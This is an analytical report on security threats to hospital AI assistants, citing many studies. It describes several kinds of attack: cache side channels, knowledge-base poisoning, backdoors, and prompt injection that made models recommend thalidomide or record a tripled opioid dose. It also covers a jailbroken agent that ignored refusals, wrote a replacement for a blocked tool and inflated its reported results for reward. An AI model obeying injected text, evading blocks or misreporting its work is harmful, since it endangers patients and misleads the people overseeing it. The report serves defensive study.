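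In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They compared response times for random prompts with those for prompts that began with text another account had just sent. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache across customers. Gu and colleagues notified the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes.

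Those changes seem to have worked for customers who connect directly, at least at the few providers retested so far. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found that all three kept accounts separate. The cache sharing returned when he sent the same kinds of requests through OpenRouter, a reseller of access to many providers. OpenRouter forwarded everyone's requests under its own accounts, so each provider saw a single customer. All of his test requests to Groq read from another account's cache, compared with 4.8% of those to OpenAI. The sharing stopped when he used OpenRouter with his own provider accounts.

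Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025, but Sun, Cai and colleagues still found it in August 2026 (*KeyPooling*, 2026). They sent four requests from two accounts: the first account sent a long random text, the second sent the same text, the first repeated it, and the second sent something unrelated. The provider reports how much of each prompt came from the cache, so the researchers didn't need to infer this from response times. If only the two middle requests used the cache, the second account must have read what the first one stored. This happened for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested on OpenRouter, which accounted for about a third of the token volume in their sampling frame.

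Resellers can't easily fix this by giving each customer a separate account. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and does not let customers create additional organisations themselves. Anthropic separates them by workspace but allows an organisation only 100 workspaces. As Sun and colleagues point out, a reseller with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace.

A hospital can have this problem without using a reseller. If the company that built its assistant serves 40 hospitals through one provider account, the provider treats all 40 as one customer and doesn't isolate them from each other. Fahey warns that any service forwarding requests under a shared account could cause the same sharing.

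An attacker who had a copy of the hospital's system prompt could use a shared cache to confirm that someone was using it, but not to identify which customer. Recovering a patient's message is much harder because the attacker would have to guess it piece by piece. Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words on one commercial route, but each word was one of four candidates they knew in advance, and the attempt took 258 requests. They found no stable way to recover arbitrary text from a commercial service. Current evidence gives more reason for concern about confidential prompts and standard documents than about individual patients' messages.

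A provider can't hide the time difference just by delaying the first token of a cached response, because the model keeps generating tokens in the meantime and the next ones arrive in a burst that reveals the delay. *Mirage* (2026) proposes a defence that avoids the burst and slows only requests that look like part of an attack. It has to make the responses to those requests almost as slow as the slowest uncached responses, because smaller delays left differences that an attacker could measure. Delays would also give little protection if the provider still reported the number of cached tokens.

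### Poisoned knowledge bases

A knowledge base is a collection of documents that the application searches before the model answers. The hospital's might contain its prescribing rules, clinic leaflets and referral criteria. An attacker can plant instructions there, as in a malicious email, or false information. The assistant is designed to base its answers on the documents it finds, so false information in them leads it to give wrong answers.

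PoisonedRAG describes an experiment in which attackers added five malicious texts for each question they targeted to a knowledge base of millions of documents. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time. A large collection gives little protection because the application retrieves only the few documents that best match a question, and attackers can write theirs to match.

The experiment assumes that attackers can add documents and know roughly what users will ask. The first assumption is often false for prescribing rules, which may be editable only by a few named people. It is true for patient records, because the hospital files messages that patients send. Suppose a man who wants more sedatives writes that his last doctor doubled the dose, and the message goes into his record. Six months later, the assistant retrieves it and lists the higher dose under his medical history in a draft. The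 claim looks like the hospital's own information, and the nurse who reads the draft has no reason to connect it with his message.

Natanzi and Tang also list out-of-date documents among the weaknesses of systems that retrieve text. Even without an attacker, a dosing rule that the hospital replaced last year can lead the assistant to write the same wrong draft as a planted rule would.

Planted content can also slow an assistant down. Some models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. In an attack called OverThink, researchers planted decoy puzzles in retrieved text, which made the models reason for much longer without changing their final answers. Zhou and colleagues report slowdowns of up to 46 times. The hospital or its developer would pay for the extra tokens, and the nurse might give up on the assistant when she most needs it.

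### Which model answered?

A hospital that pays for a particular model expects to receive that model's answers and to pay for the tokens it used. Zhou and colleagues call this service integrity. For every request *x*, the distance between the service's probability distribution over answers, *S*(*x*), and the contracted model's, *M*\*(*x*), must not exceed an agreed margin ε, which allows for small differences caused by hardware. The bill must also match the published price for the tokens used.

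A 2024 audit of Llama services compared samples of each service's answers with samples from Meta's published models and found that 11 of 31 access points differed. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the method had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the kinds of distortion the auditors tried, so it could have missed some changes, and 11 may be an undercount. Hosting companies have had more than two years to change their systems since then, so the proportion is weak evidence about the same services today.

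A hospital can learn almost nothing about which model it is getting from one sample per patient, since a good model sometimes writes a poor draft and a cheap model often writes a good one. The bill is just as hard to check, because the customer pays for hidden reasoning, which Zhou and colleagues note often runs to more than ten times as many tokens as the answer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) proposes a way for outsiders to check whether a service inflates its token counts.

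Well-intentioned changes can also cause harm. Suppose the hospital tests its assistant in March and finds that it always mentions dizziness when a patient's message reports it. In June, the provider updates the model to write shorter answers, which most customers like. The assistant now sometimes leaves the dizziness out. The hospital changed nothing, but its March test results no longer reflect how the assistant behaves.

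The hospital also depends on the provider to keep patients' messages confidential and the service running. The provider has to decrypt a patient's message to process it, and may keep a log. The service can fail, and a provider can suspend a model, for instance after someone jailbreaks it. A ward that has stopped training people to write referral summaries by hand would then struggle to produce them, even though nobody had attacked the hospital itself.

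### The provider's suppliers

Providers use data, model files and software that other people made. Zhou and colleagues report that one scan of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts that ran code on the computer that loaded them. Attackers can also poison training data, for example by buying an expired web domain that is still on a list of training sources and putting their own text there.

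A poisoned model may behave normally until a particular word or phrase triggers a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor. In laboratory experiments, backdoors that researchers built into models survived standard safety training. The hospital is unlikely to find a backdoor by testing ordinary letters, because only the attacker knows the trigger. None of the 50 defences in the survey by Zhou and colleagues targets supply-chain attackers.

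The developer can also weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the provider's own interface. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also made the model less safe. Hospitals have more reason to worry about harmless examples, because a developer might fine-tune the assistant on thousands of past replies to match the hospital's tone. Nobody may think to check afterwards whether it still refuses what it refused before.

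### Would a self-run model be safer?

A hospital could run an openly available model on its own machines. This would remove some of these points of attack, leave others unchanged and give the hospital new work.

| | Hosted model | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Possible, but the provider may add filters | Possible, and the hospital must supply any filters |
| Observers on the network | Anyone on the route to the provider | Mainly people inside the hospital's network |
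| Shared servers and caches | Other customers, unless the provider separates them | Only the hospital's own departments |
| Changes to the model | The provider decides when | The hospital decides when |
| New security flaws | The provider can fix them for everyone | The hospital must learn of them and fix them |
| Malicious model files | The provider has to check | The hospital has to check |

Hosting exposes the hospital to risks from other customers, a longer network route, model changes it doesn't control and dependence on another company. Prompt injection and ordinary mistakes are risks with any language model. A model running on the hospital's own computers is just as likely to follow a poisoned guideline or misread a dose.

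Running a model locally doesn't completely remove side channels. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers have reconstructed other users' prompts through the caches of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. A hospital that used one of them for both its psychiatry ward and its canteen chatbot would have the shared-cache problem on a small scale. The software has settings that separate users, but someone has to know about them and turn them on.

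The main security advantage of hosting is that one repair reaches every customer. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak that way, and the packet padding reached customers of four large providers within about four months of the first warning, presumably including some who never heard of the problem. If each hospital had run its own model, each would have had to notice the research, understand it and change its software. A provider can also watch for attacks across all its customers, so detecting an attempted attack on a bank can help it protect a hospital later the same day.

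A central fix only helps if the provider decides to make it. Customers of the companies that declined to fix Whisper Leak could turn off streaming or leave, but they couldn't add padding on the provider's servers. If a hospital with two overworked IT staff ran its own assistant, it would probably exchange risks it can't control for tasks it won't do well. A defence department with its own security engineers might reasonably choose to run its own.

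### How an attack surface expands

A hosted assistant's attack surface can grow in four ways. The assistant can read from more sources, it can have more tools and permissions, more people can use it, and more companies can handle its traffic.

Each additional user is another person who might try a jailbreak and another password that someone might steal. Each additional company can read the traffic, and OpenRouter is an example of how one intermediary can undo the separation a provider has built. More tools give an eavesdropper more traffic to study, because the assistant contacts the model again after each step. When Pouryousef and colleagues had groups of AI agents work together on ten types of task, their classifier identified the type with up to 90.7% accuracy, although this too was a laboratory test with a small open model.

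Sources and tools have a less obvious effect, because their numbers multiply to give the number of possible routes for stealing data. Imagine a simpler hospital assistant that reads patient records and shows drafts to the nurse. It reads nothing that outsiders can write, and it can't send anything. Under Willison's conditions, an outsider who wants to steal records needs a source they can write to and a way to send data out. With *s* such sources and *e* ways to send data out, there are *s* × *e* possible routes. This assistant currently has none, because *s* and *e* are both 0.

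The hospital now connects a mailbox that the assistant can read but not send from. With one input that an attacker can write to and no outbound channels, there are still 1 × 0 = 0 routes for stealing records. A malicious email could distort a draft, but it couldn't make the assistant send records outside the hospital.

If the hospital had instead connected a tool that sends letters to other practices, there would be 0 × 1 = 0 routes. The assistant might still send a letter to the wrong practice by mistake, but an outsider would have no way to instruct it to do so.

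With both the mailbox and the letter tool connected, there is 1 × 1 = 1 route for theft. An outsider can send an email telling the assistant to put a patient's record in a letter and send it to an address the outsider controls. If different teams had approved the two connections, each could have correctly reported that its connection alone opened no such route.

The number of routes grows quickly because each such source can be combined with each way out. An assistant with three sources and two ways out has six routes. A fourth source adds two more, and a third way out then adds another four. One new connection for a single department may add more routes than the hospital had in its first year.

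This count measures opportunities, not risk. A letter that a clinician must approve is much less useful to an attacker for getting data out than an image that loads by itself, but the formula gives them equal weight. The count also covers only theft. An operator can still use it as a prompt to look again whenever either number changes. One approval can change both, since permission to use a mailbox may cover sending as well as reading.

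Attackers can also combine attacks across several boundaries. Zhou and colleagues describe an application that uses a reseller and reads web pages. A malicious page gets the assistant to send out private data, another customer recovers the system prompt through a shared cache, and the reseller switches to a cheaper model and overcharges. Each step has a precedent in the literature, but only seven of the 120 studies examine more than one layer of such a system, and none tests how defences at different layers work together. A hospital that connects a model to a mailbox and a letter tool therefore still has to test the combined system itself, even if each part has already been tested.

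## The kinds of harm

An instruction hidden in a message to the hospital might make the assistant copy someone's record into a reply to the attacker, or add a false allergy to that record. Although the attack is the same until the last step, staff can delete the false allergy once they notice it but cannot undo the disclosure of the record.

| Harm | Who suffers | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Injury through bad advice or action | The person who relies on the output | A wrong answer, or a tool that carries out a wrong action |
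| Disclosure of confidential data | The people the data describes, then the operator | A reply, link or tool carries data out, or someone spies on the conversation |
| Corrupted records and decisions | Anyone affected by a later decision | False text enters a record that people or assistants trust |
| Misuse by insiders | Patients, customers and colleagues | An employee with a valid login uses the assistant for private ends |
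| Loss of service | Everyone who is waiting for the work | An attack, a breakdown or a suspended model |
| Harm to outsiders | People with no connection to the assistant | Someone uses a jailbroken model as a tool against them |

Insider misuse overlaps with the other harms in the table, because an employee can cause any of them. It has its own row because employees need access to do their jobs, so measures that keep strangers out do little to stop them.

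### Injury through bad advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested whether an attacker could get a model to give patients dangerous advice by adding text to their messages. Five doctors on the Korean team graded 12 invented scenarios by the harm that the advice could do:

- Three scenarios were of moderate harm. The attacker promoted red ginseng, a herbal remedy, for example to a patient with diabetes who might then put off proper treatment.
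- Four were of high harm. They involved ginseng for cancer or bleeding, and the opioid oxycodone for a cough.
- Five were of extremely high harm. They included oxycodone for toothache, a toxic combination of drugs for a patient with depression, and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

Each conversation had six turns. The simulated patient asked for treatment at the third turn, where the researchers' software inserted the attacker's text. In seven scenarios, the text used details of the patient's case to make the product sound reasonable. In the five most harmful ones, it cited invented studies or guidelines. The model made its main recommendation at the fourth turn, followed by a question about safety and some follow-up advice.

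The researchers ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, both with and without the attacker's text, for a total of 216 conversations. The models gave unsafe advice at the fourth turn in 102 of the 108 conversations with the injected text (94.4%) and in at most four of the 108 without it (the paper gives two different counts).

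All six failed attacks involved Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts and resisted three attempts to make it recommend an opioid. Lee and colleagues report success rates of 93.3% for high harm and 91.7% for extremely high harm. They probably swapped these figures, because the number of conversations behind each matches the other category in their list of scenarios.

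At the sixth turn, after the question about safety, the unsafe advice remained in 75 of the 108 conversations (69.4%), ranging from 31 of 36 for Gemini to 14 of 36 for Claude. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reports persistence above 80% for all three models, which is wrong for Claude. In the opioid scenarios, the attack explains only part of the unsafe advice. Half of the attacked conversations still contained it at the end, but so did 28% of the controls, in a milder form.

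In October 2025, the team tried a refined attack on three larger models, using only the thalidomide scenario. The attack imitated malicious code in the patient's browser that adds hidden instructions to the first message before it leaves the computer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five of their runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. In Claude's remaining run, the attacker's material appeared in the conversation before the model corrected itself. No model recommended the drug in the control runs.

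Five runs per model are very few. A model that complied only 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of complying in all five runs. The researchers had also changed the attack, so Claude 3 Haiku's three refusals don't show that the older model was safer than the newer one.

The comparison with the controls leaves little doubt that the inserted text caused the bad advice. The study doesn't show how often real patients would be harmed, because its patients were scripts and no doctor or pharmacist was there to intervene. A real patient would struggle to get thalidomide without a prescription, but anyone can buy ginseng, so the least dramatic scenarios may be the most realistic. The ginseng attacks worked in all 45 attempts and persisted in 41.

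The browser test also assumes that the attacker already controls the patient's browser, so its success rates don't include the difficulty of getting code onto the patient's computer. An attacker with that control could change the answer on the screen without involving the model. The one advantage of attacking through the model is that its answers to the patient's follow-up questions will also support the false advice.

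Newer models have since replaced all six that the team tested. Current models may do better or worse, and an operator would have to repeat the test to find out.

An operator could detect this attack by comparing the message on the patient's screen with the one the provider received. Few patients would think to do this, and the advice may look normal. Checking every recommended drug against the patient's pregnancy status and other medicines would catch thalidomide, but probably not ginseng recommended for a cough that turns out to be serious.

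Users can also bring harm on themselves. In *Do No Harm*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built simulated counselling clients from records of therapy conversations. Each client tried to get a model to approve of something dangerous, such as self-harm, and changed its approach when the model resisted, for example by asking for reassurance, claiming expertise or talking in metaphors. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe responses in 71% or 74% of cases, depending on the scoring method. Two models trained specially for counselling did worse, at 81% to 88%.

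On average across the models, 44% of responses showed what the researchers call toxic empathy, in which the model supports a client so warmly that it endorses a harmful belief or plan. The client would probably find such a conversation helpful, so complaints would be a poor way to detect the problem. Other language models scored these responses, and the simulated clients were trying to cause a failure, though a person in despair might say similar things without trying to manipulate anyone.

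People have died after using chatbots in ordinary ways, with no attacker involved. Mindgard cites a Californian teenager who died after asking ChatGPT how to mix prescription and recreational drugs. The timing does not prove that the advice killed him, but the case comes closer to demonstrating harm than any simulation does.

### Corrupted records and decisions

A false entry in a record can do harm long after the conversation that produced it. The clearest test of this involved Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the programme was the first state-approved one in the United States to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

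The state announced the programme on 6 January 2026, and Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot three days later. The testers gave it a press bulletin from a regulator they had made up, which tripled the standard starting dose of the opioid OxyContin to 30 milligrams every 12 hours. They then posed as a patient with back pain and asked for the standard dose. The chatbot wrote the tripled dose into the summary it prepares for a doctor before a video consultation.

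A doctor reading the summary would see a recommendation from the software and no sign that the patient had influenced it. Mindgard also found that Doctronic stored the summary and added it to later chats as medical history, so the false dose reappeared in a new chat without another jailbreak, even if the user had deleted the original chat.

Mindgard corrupted a note in its test but did not show that this would affect a patient's treatment. It did not request a prescription or involve a doctor, so nobody knows whether a doctor would have noticed the dose. Mindgard also concedes in its report that American doctors can't prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person.

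Doctronic mainly objects that Mindgard tested the wrong system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, says that the Utah version gets the patient's medications from their records and can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed. It works from a fixed list of 190 drugs, excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin and cannot change a dose. These limits are set in ordinary code that the chatbot cannot change. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

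If Pavelle's description is accurate, the attack would not have worked on a renewal in Utah. His claim that the result was limited to a single session is less convincing. The chat did not affect other users, but the stored summary affected the same user's later sessions. Mindgard says Doctronic's support system twice closed its report with an automated reply. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the researchers believed the flaws were still there in March.

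The Utah programme has also produced some evidence about mistakes that happen without an attack. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a plan for doctors to review the system's output for the first 250 patients. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that in October doctors still had to approve every renewal. The system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

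The doctors would not simply have accepted the other 9% of the recommended renewals. Some of these disagreements may have been about minor matters, and the reviewers are Doctronic's own employees. But the disagreements show how a hospital could notice a corrupted decision by having someone who knows the patient's history check the proposed action against it. A reviewer who sees only the assistant's summary would miss the kind of error that Mindgard planted.

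### Disclosure of confidential data

An assistant that can search patient records can also reveal them. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a poorly secured assistant to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV. In a test, the EchoLeak attack also exposed data, without any action by the user. In both cases, the assistant has permission to read the data but discloses it to the wrong person.

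Criminals have also stolen AI conversations by a simpler method, spying on the browser. In January 2026, Hackread reported that two malicious Chrome extensions using the names of ChatGPT and DeepSeek had recorded the AI chats of more than a million users. The extensions were in roughly the same position as the attacker in Lee and colleagues' browser test, so that test's setup is plausible. Such an extension could steal a patient's message from a hospital even if the hospital had an excellent model and a careful provider.

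Data theft is hard to notice because the original data stays in place. The hospital might spot an unusual request in its network records, or learn of the theft when someone offers the data for sale. By then it can reset stolen passwords, but it has no way to make a patient's HIV status private again. The harm also depends on the patient. A leaked appointment for a blood test may not matter to one person but may lead to another losing her job.

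### Misuse by insiders

A hospital clerk can look up a neighbour's medical history without an assistant if his login allows it, but an assistant can make this faster. He might ask for a list of everyone on his street who takes antidepressants, which would take him days if he had to open each record. The request needs no jailbreak if the application gives the assistant wider access than the clerk should have.

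Such snooping can last for years. Cybernews' *Trump Mobile hackers target health records of 2 million Texans* reports that employees of the Texas health and social services agency illegally opened clients' records between June 2021 and December 2024, in a breach that affected more than 61,000 people. No AI assistant was involved, but one could make snooping harder to trace if the records system logs only that the assistant opened a file and not which employee asked it to.

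Some employees can do more damage by editing the system prompt. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious False Health Information* describes a test in which researchers used hidden instructions of this kind to make commercial models produce health disinformation, including the claim that garlic can replace antibiotics. A resentful administrator could do the same to a hospital's assistant, and patients would see the false advice under the hospital's name. Requiring a second person to approve every change to the prompt would make this much easier to notice.

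An insider might also ask an assistant for advice, such as the identity-theft instructions that Mindgard got from Heidi. A real doctor following those instructions would already have the necessary records open.

### Loss of service

Staff lose access to an assistant when an attacker overloads it, the network fails or the provider withdraws the model, as happened with the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. If a hospital uses its assistant to draft letters, losing it might slow work for an afternoon. The consequences are worse if the assistant sorts incoming messages by urgency and no staff are reading them.

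Attacks on hospital computers other than AI assistants show how serious the harm can be. Cybernews reports that the University of New Mexico's health system diverted ambulances and cancelled surgeries after a ransomware gang claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines. When the gang realised that some of the machines supported patient care, it apologised and offered the hospitals a free way to unlock their files. The university did not call the event a ransomware attack, and no AI assistant was involved. The case is evidence that losing essential computers can disrupt patient care, but it does not show that losing today's AI assistants would have the same effect.

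A complete loss of service is the easiest harm to notice, while a partial loss is harder to detect. If the assistant starts refusing a toxicologist's questions about overdoses, for example, the dashboard may still show the service running normally. A provider's failure can also affect many operators at once, all of whom would then need staff to do the work by hand on the same day.

### Harm to people who use no assistant

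In November 2026, Malbear Labs, a non-profit that studies malicious software, published evidence of an attack carried out largely by an AI agent. It had found the attacker's working folder unprotected on the internet, with the agent's reports and transcripts of more than 70 sessions inside. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, the agent spent over two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services.

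The agent ran on a Chinese model, DeepSeek Flash. Its operator used a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters to instruct it to treat any refusal as a malfunction, and the transcripts contained no refusals. The operator chose a range of targets and put three machines off limits. The operator's other messages were as short as "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement.

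The agent got in through a flaw in Cisco BroadWorks, which runs telephone services. Cisco had published a fix in August. It then moved further into the network through flaws catalogued in 2020 and 2013. The transcripts show the agent extracting passwords, private keys and data from a healthcare organisation's directory of user accounts. The agent also reported reaching millions of patient records in a database that still had its default login.

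The patient records are the least certain part of the story. An agent's own report is weak evidence, especially since this agent's instructions awarded it points for successful break-ins, as Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, told Știrile ProTV. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Malbear did not say in its post whether it had checked the claims with any victim, how much data left the network or whether the agent breached all 13 organisations. There is some support for the method of entry, since the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the Cisco flaw to its list of actively exploited flaws on 10 November, according to Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट*.

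The attack did not depend on any victim having an AI assistant. The attacker used the model to find unpatched software and an unchanged password. A hospital that had banned AI would have been just as exposed, and so would its patients, who could hardly have known which company hosted their records. Installing updates promptly and changing the password would have helped a great deal.

How much the jailbreak contributed is also unclear. In The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, Charles Li of the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 describes DeepSeek's restrictions on hacking as very low, so a shorter prompt might have been enough. Infosecurity Magazine does not mention whether the attacker used DeepSeek's own servers, where the provider would have had a chance to notice, or ran a copy of the model, which nobody outside could have cut off.

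Attackers have used hosted models in similar ways. Trend Micro describes a Russian-speaking attacker who used Google's Gemini, through a command-line tool, to control eight computers in a dental clinic and reach its patient database. The attacker typed what he wanted, and the model set up the servers and fixed connection problems. The clinic was not Google's customer and had no contract under which to complain.

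Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a much less successful attempt, in which a hacker in China told an agent running on DeepSeek to find and attack vulnerable servers. None of the autonomous attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and got into three. Researchers discovered the operation because the agent had misconfigured a file server, much as Malbear found an open folder. Both cases came to light through careless mistakes, and more careful attackers may be harder to find.

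Criminals can use an AI assistant to defraud people outside the system without breaking into it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a criminal group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write messages for a romance scam. Another scam often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, starting with replies to their posts about golf. A request for a friendly message about golf breaks no obvious rule, so such a scam may not need a jailbreak. The provider can look for patterns across many requests, which a victim who sees only one correspondent cannot do.

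### Comparing the harms

| Harm | Severity | Reversibility | Detectability | Spread | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice or action | Up to death | Often none after injury | Low if the advice looks normal | Usually one person per conversation | Tests with simulated patients, and reported deaths after ordinary use |
| Corrupted records | From nuisance to death | Good at first, worse once others act | Low, because the entry looks official | Everyone who relies on the record | A test on Doctronic's public chatbot |
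| Disclosure | From embarrassment to danger | Almost none | Low, because nothing is missing | One record or a whole database | Real spying on AI chats, and tests such as EchoLeak |
| Insider misuse | Depends on what the insider does | Depends on what the insider does | Low unless someone reviews the logs | As far as the insider's access | A real breach without an assistant, and tests |
| Loss of service | From delay to death | The service returns, but missed care may not | High if the loss is complete | All users, sometimes many operators | Real disruption without an assistant |
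| Harm to outsiders | From fraud to a stolen database | Varies | Low until the victim investigates | Anyone the attacker can reach | Real intrusions and scams, some of uncertain scale |

The strongest evidence of deliberate harm concerns outsiders, and this is the kind of harm that an assistant's operator can do least about. Evidence for the harms an operator can most directly prevent, such as a false dose planted in a patient's notes, comes mostly from tests. This may be because attackers can make money more easily from stolen data than from a wrong prescription, and because a wrong prescription looks like an ordinary mistake, so nobody investigates it as an attack.

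A daily review of the assistant's replies could protect many patients from false entries, because a nurse can remove them before anyone acts on them. It would come too late to prevent disclosure, which the hospital has to block before the reply goes out.

A harm that affects many patients is worse but can also be easier to find. Nolla Health, another company with a pilot in Utah, uses AI to prescribe acne treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that after the first 500 patients, a doctor will check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. If the doctor picks 10% at random, a single wrong prescription has a 90% chance of not being reviewed. If the same fault affects 22 prescriptions, the chance that none is reviewed is about 0.9²², or 10%. The check would probably reveal a software fault that widespread in the same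 month, but it would usually miss an attack on one patient.

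## Does wider use raise the stakes?

As more hospitals adopt assistants, an attack that nobody notices can harm more patients. But wider use also pays for more testing and quicker repairs, and an assistant may prevent mistakes that tired staff would have made. The argument that harm will grow anyway has five premises:

1. Organisations are giving assistants work in which errors are costly.
2. Some attacks still succeed.
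3. People and software act on the assistants' outputs without catching every bad one.
4. Many operators depend on a few models.
5. Attackers gain from trying.

The conclusion is that the expected loss from assistants rises with their use.

The premises imply that each deployment has some expected loss, but wider use raises the total only if the loss per deployment doesn't fall as fast as the number of deployments grows. Dependence on a few models mainly changes how many operators suffer losses at the same time, and need not change the average loss.

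### The expected loss

The expected annual loss, *E*, is the product of five terms:

*E* = *N* × *a* × *p* × *u* × *L*

*N* is the number of deployments, *a* is the number of attempts on each deployment per year, and *p* is the chance that an attempt produces the wrong output or action. Of the attempts that succeed, *u* is the share that nobody catches in time, and *L* is the average loss from each uncaught one.

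Suppose that 100 hospitals each face 50 attempts a year, that 1% of attempts succeed, that staff miss half of the successes, and that each missed one costs $20,000. The expected loss is 100 × 50 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $500,000 a year. With 200 hospitals, it doubles to $1 million, but if better safeguards also halve the success rate, it stays at $500,000. If attackers also double their attempts on each hospital, the success rate has to fall to a quarter of its original value, or 0.25%, to keep the loss at $500,000.

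Each hospital's share is $5,000 whether there are 100 hospitals or 200. A health ministry that adds up every hospital's losses therefore has a reason to worry about *N* that a single hospital doesn't. Wider use makes a single hospital worse off only if it changes one of the other terms.

| Term | Likely effect of wider use | What could bring it down |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments (*N*) | Rises by definition | Keeping assistants out of some critical uses |
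| Attempts per deployment (*a*) | Probably rises, since attackers can reuse one technique on more targets | Closing inputs that outsiders can write to |
| Chance of success (*p*) | Uncertain, since assistants gain tools while providers improve safeguards | Better training, filters and application design |
| Share missed (*u*) | Probably rises as staff review more outputs and trust them more | Independent checks and warnings |
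| Loss per event (*L*) | Rises if assistants get wider access and more serious work | Narrow permissions, delays and backups |

Multiplying averages can understate the loss, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year on a bank, where a success costs $1 million, and none on a library, where it costs $1,000. The average deployment faces 10 attempts and the average loss is $500,500, so the formula gives about $10 million for the two deployments, before *p* and *u*. The correct figure is 20 × $1 million, or $20 million. It is safer to calculate the loss for each kind of deployment and then add the results.

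The growth of *N* is the least doubtful part of the argument. Much of that growth is routine paperwork, which adds little to the loss, but some of it is clinical. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 clinics in Kenya where staff could ask GPT-4o to comment on their diagnosis and treatment. Staff used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024, and use increased at nearly all the clinics over those months.

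### How often attackers try

Until recently, most evidence about prompt injection came from researchers attacking test systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for injections that people had placed on the web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

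A search of 1.2 billion web addresses found confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Searching two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections. Most were copies of one another, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were meant to extract data, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt. Website owners wrote most of the injections, often in self-defence. The largest group, with 8,894, was meant to disrupt any AI system that read the page, usually by making it output random numbers or other rubbish. There were also 4,093 instructions not to reuse personal data or copyrighted text, and 3,096 traps to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. An injection could belong to more than one group.

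The injections also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injected instructions most often, at 8%. When the models also received the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google ran a similar scan, and most of the first matches were educational material about injection. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, the company attributes most of what it found to individual website authors running experiments or playing pranks, without the advanced techniques in published research. But it found that the malicious category had grown by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the category would triple in a year, though three months is a short period to project from.

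Both scans are better evidence about crude, untargeted attacks than about targeted ones, which a hospital should fear most. Someone who wants a particular hospital's records would send that hospital a message, and neither scan covered inboxes. Khodayari and colleagues' search could also find only injections that contained known phrases, so it might well have missed something like the EchoLeak email.

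There are signs that criminals are taking prompt injection more seriously. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools to use against AI agents. Ox Security, a company that sells software security, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. It flagged some MCP servers, which are programs that connect an assistant to a tool or data source, as suspicious. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the company found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the flagged servers. That figure doesn't show what share of all MCP servers is dangerous.

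The scarcity of confirmed harm is the best evidence against the premise that attackers gain from targeting these assistants. Companies have used assistants with access to email and files for several years, and researchers have published working attacks on them. If these attacks were easy and profitable, we would expect known victims by now, but there was no known exploitation of EchoLeak or ShadowLeak. Criminals may find it easier to use stolen passwords and unpatched software.

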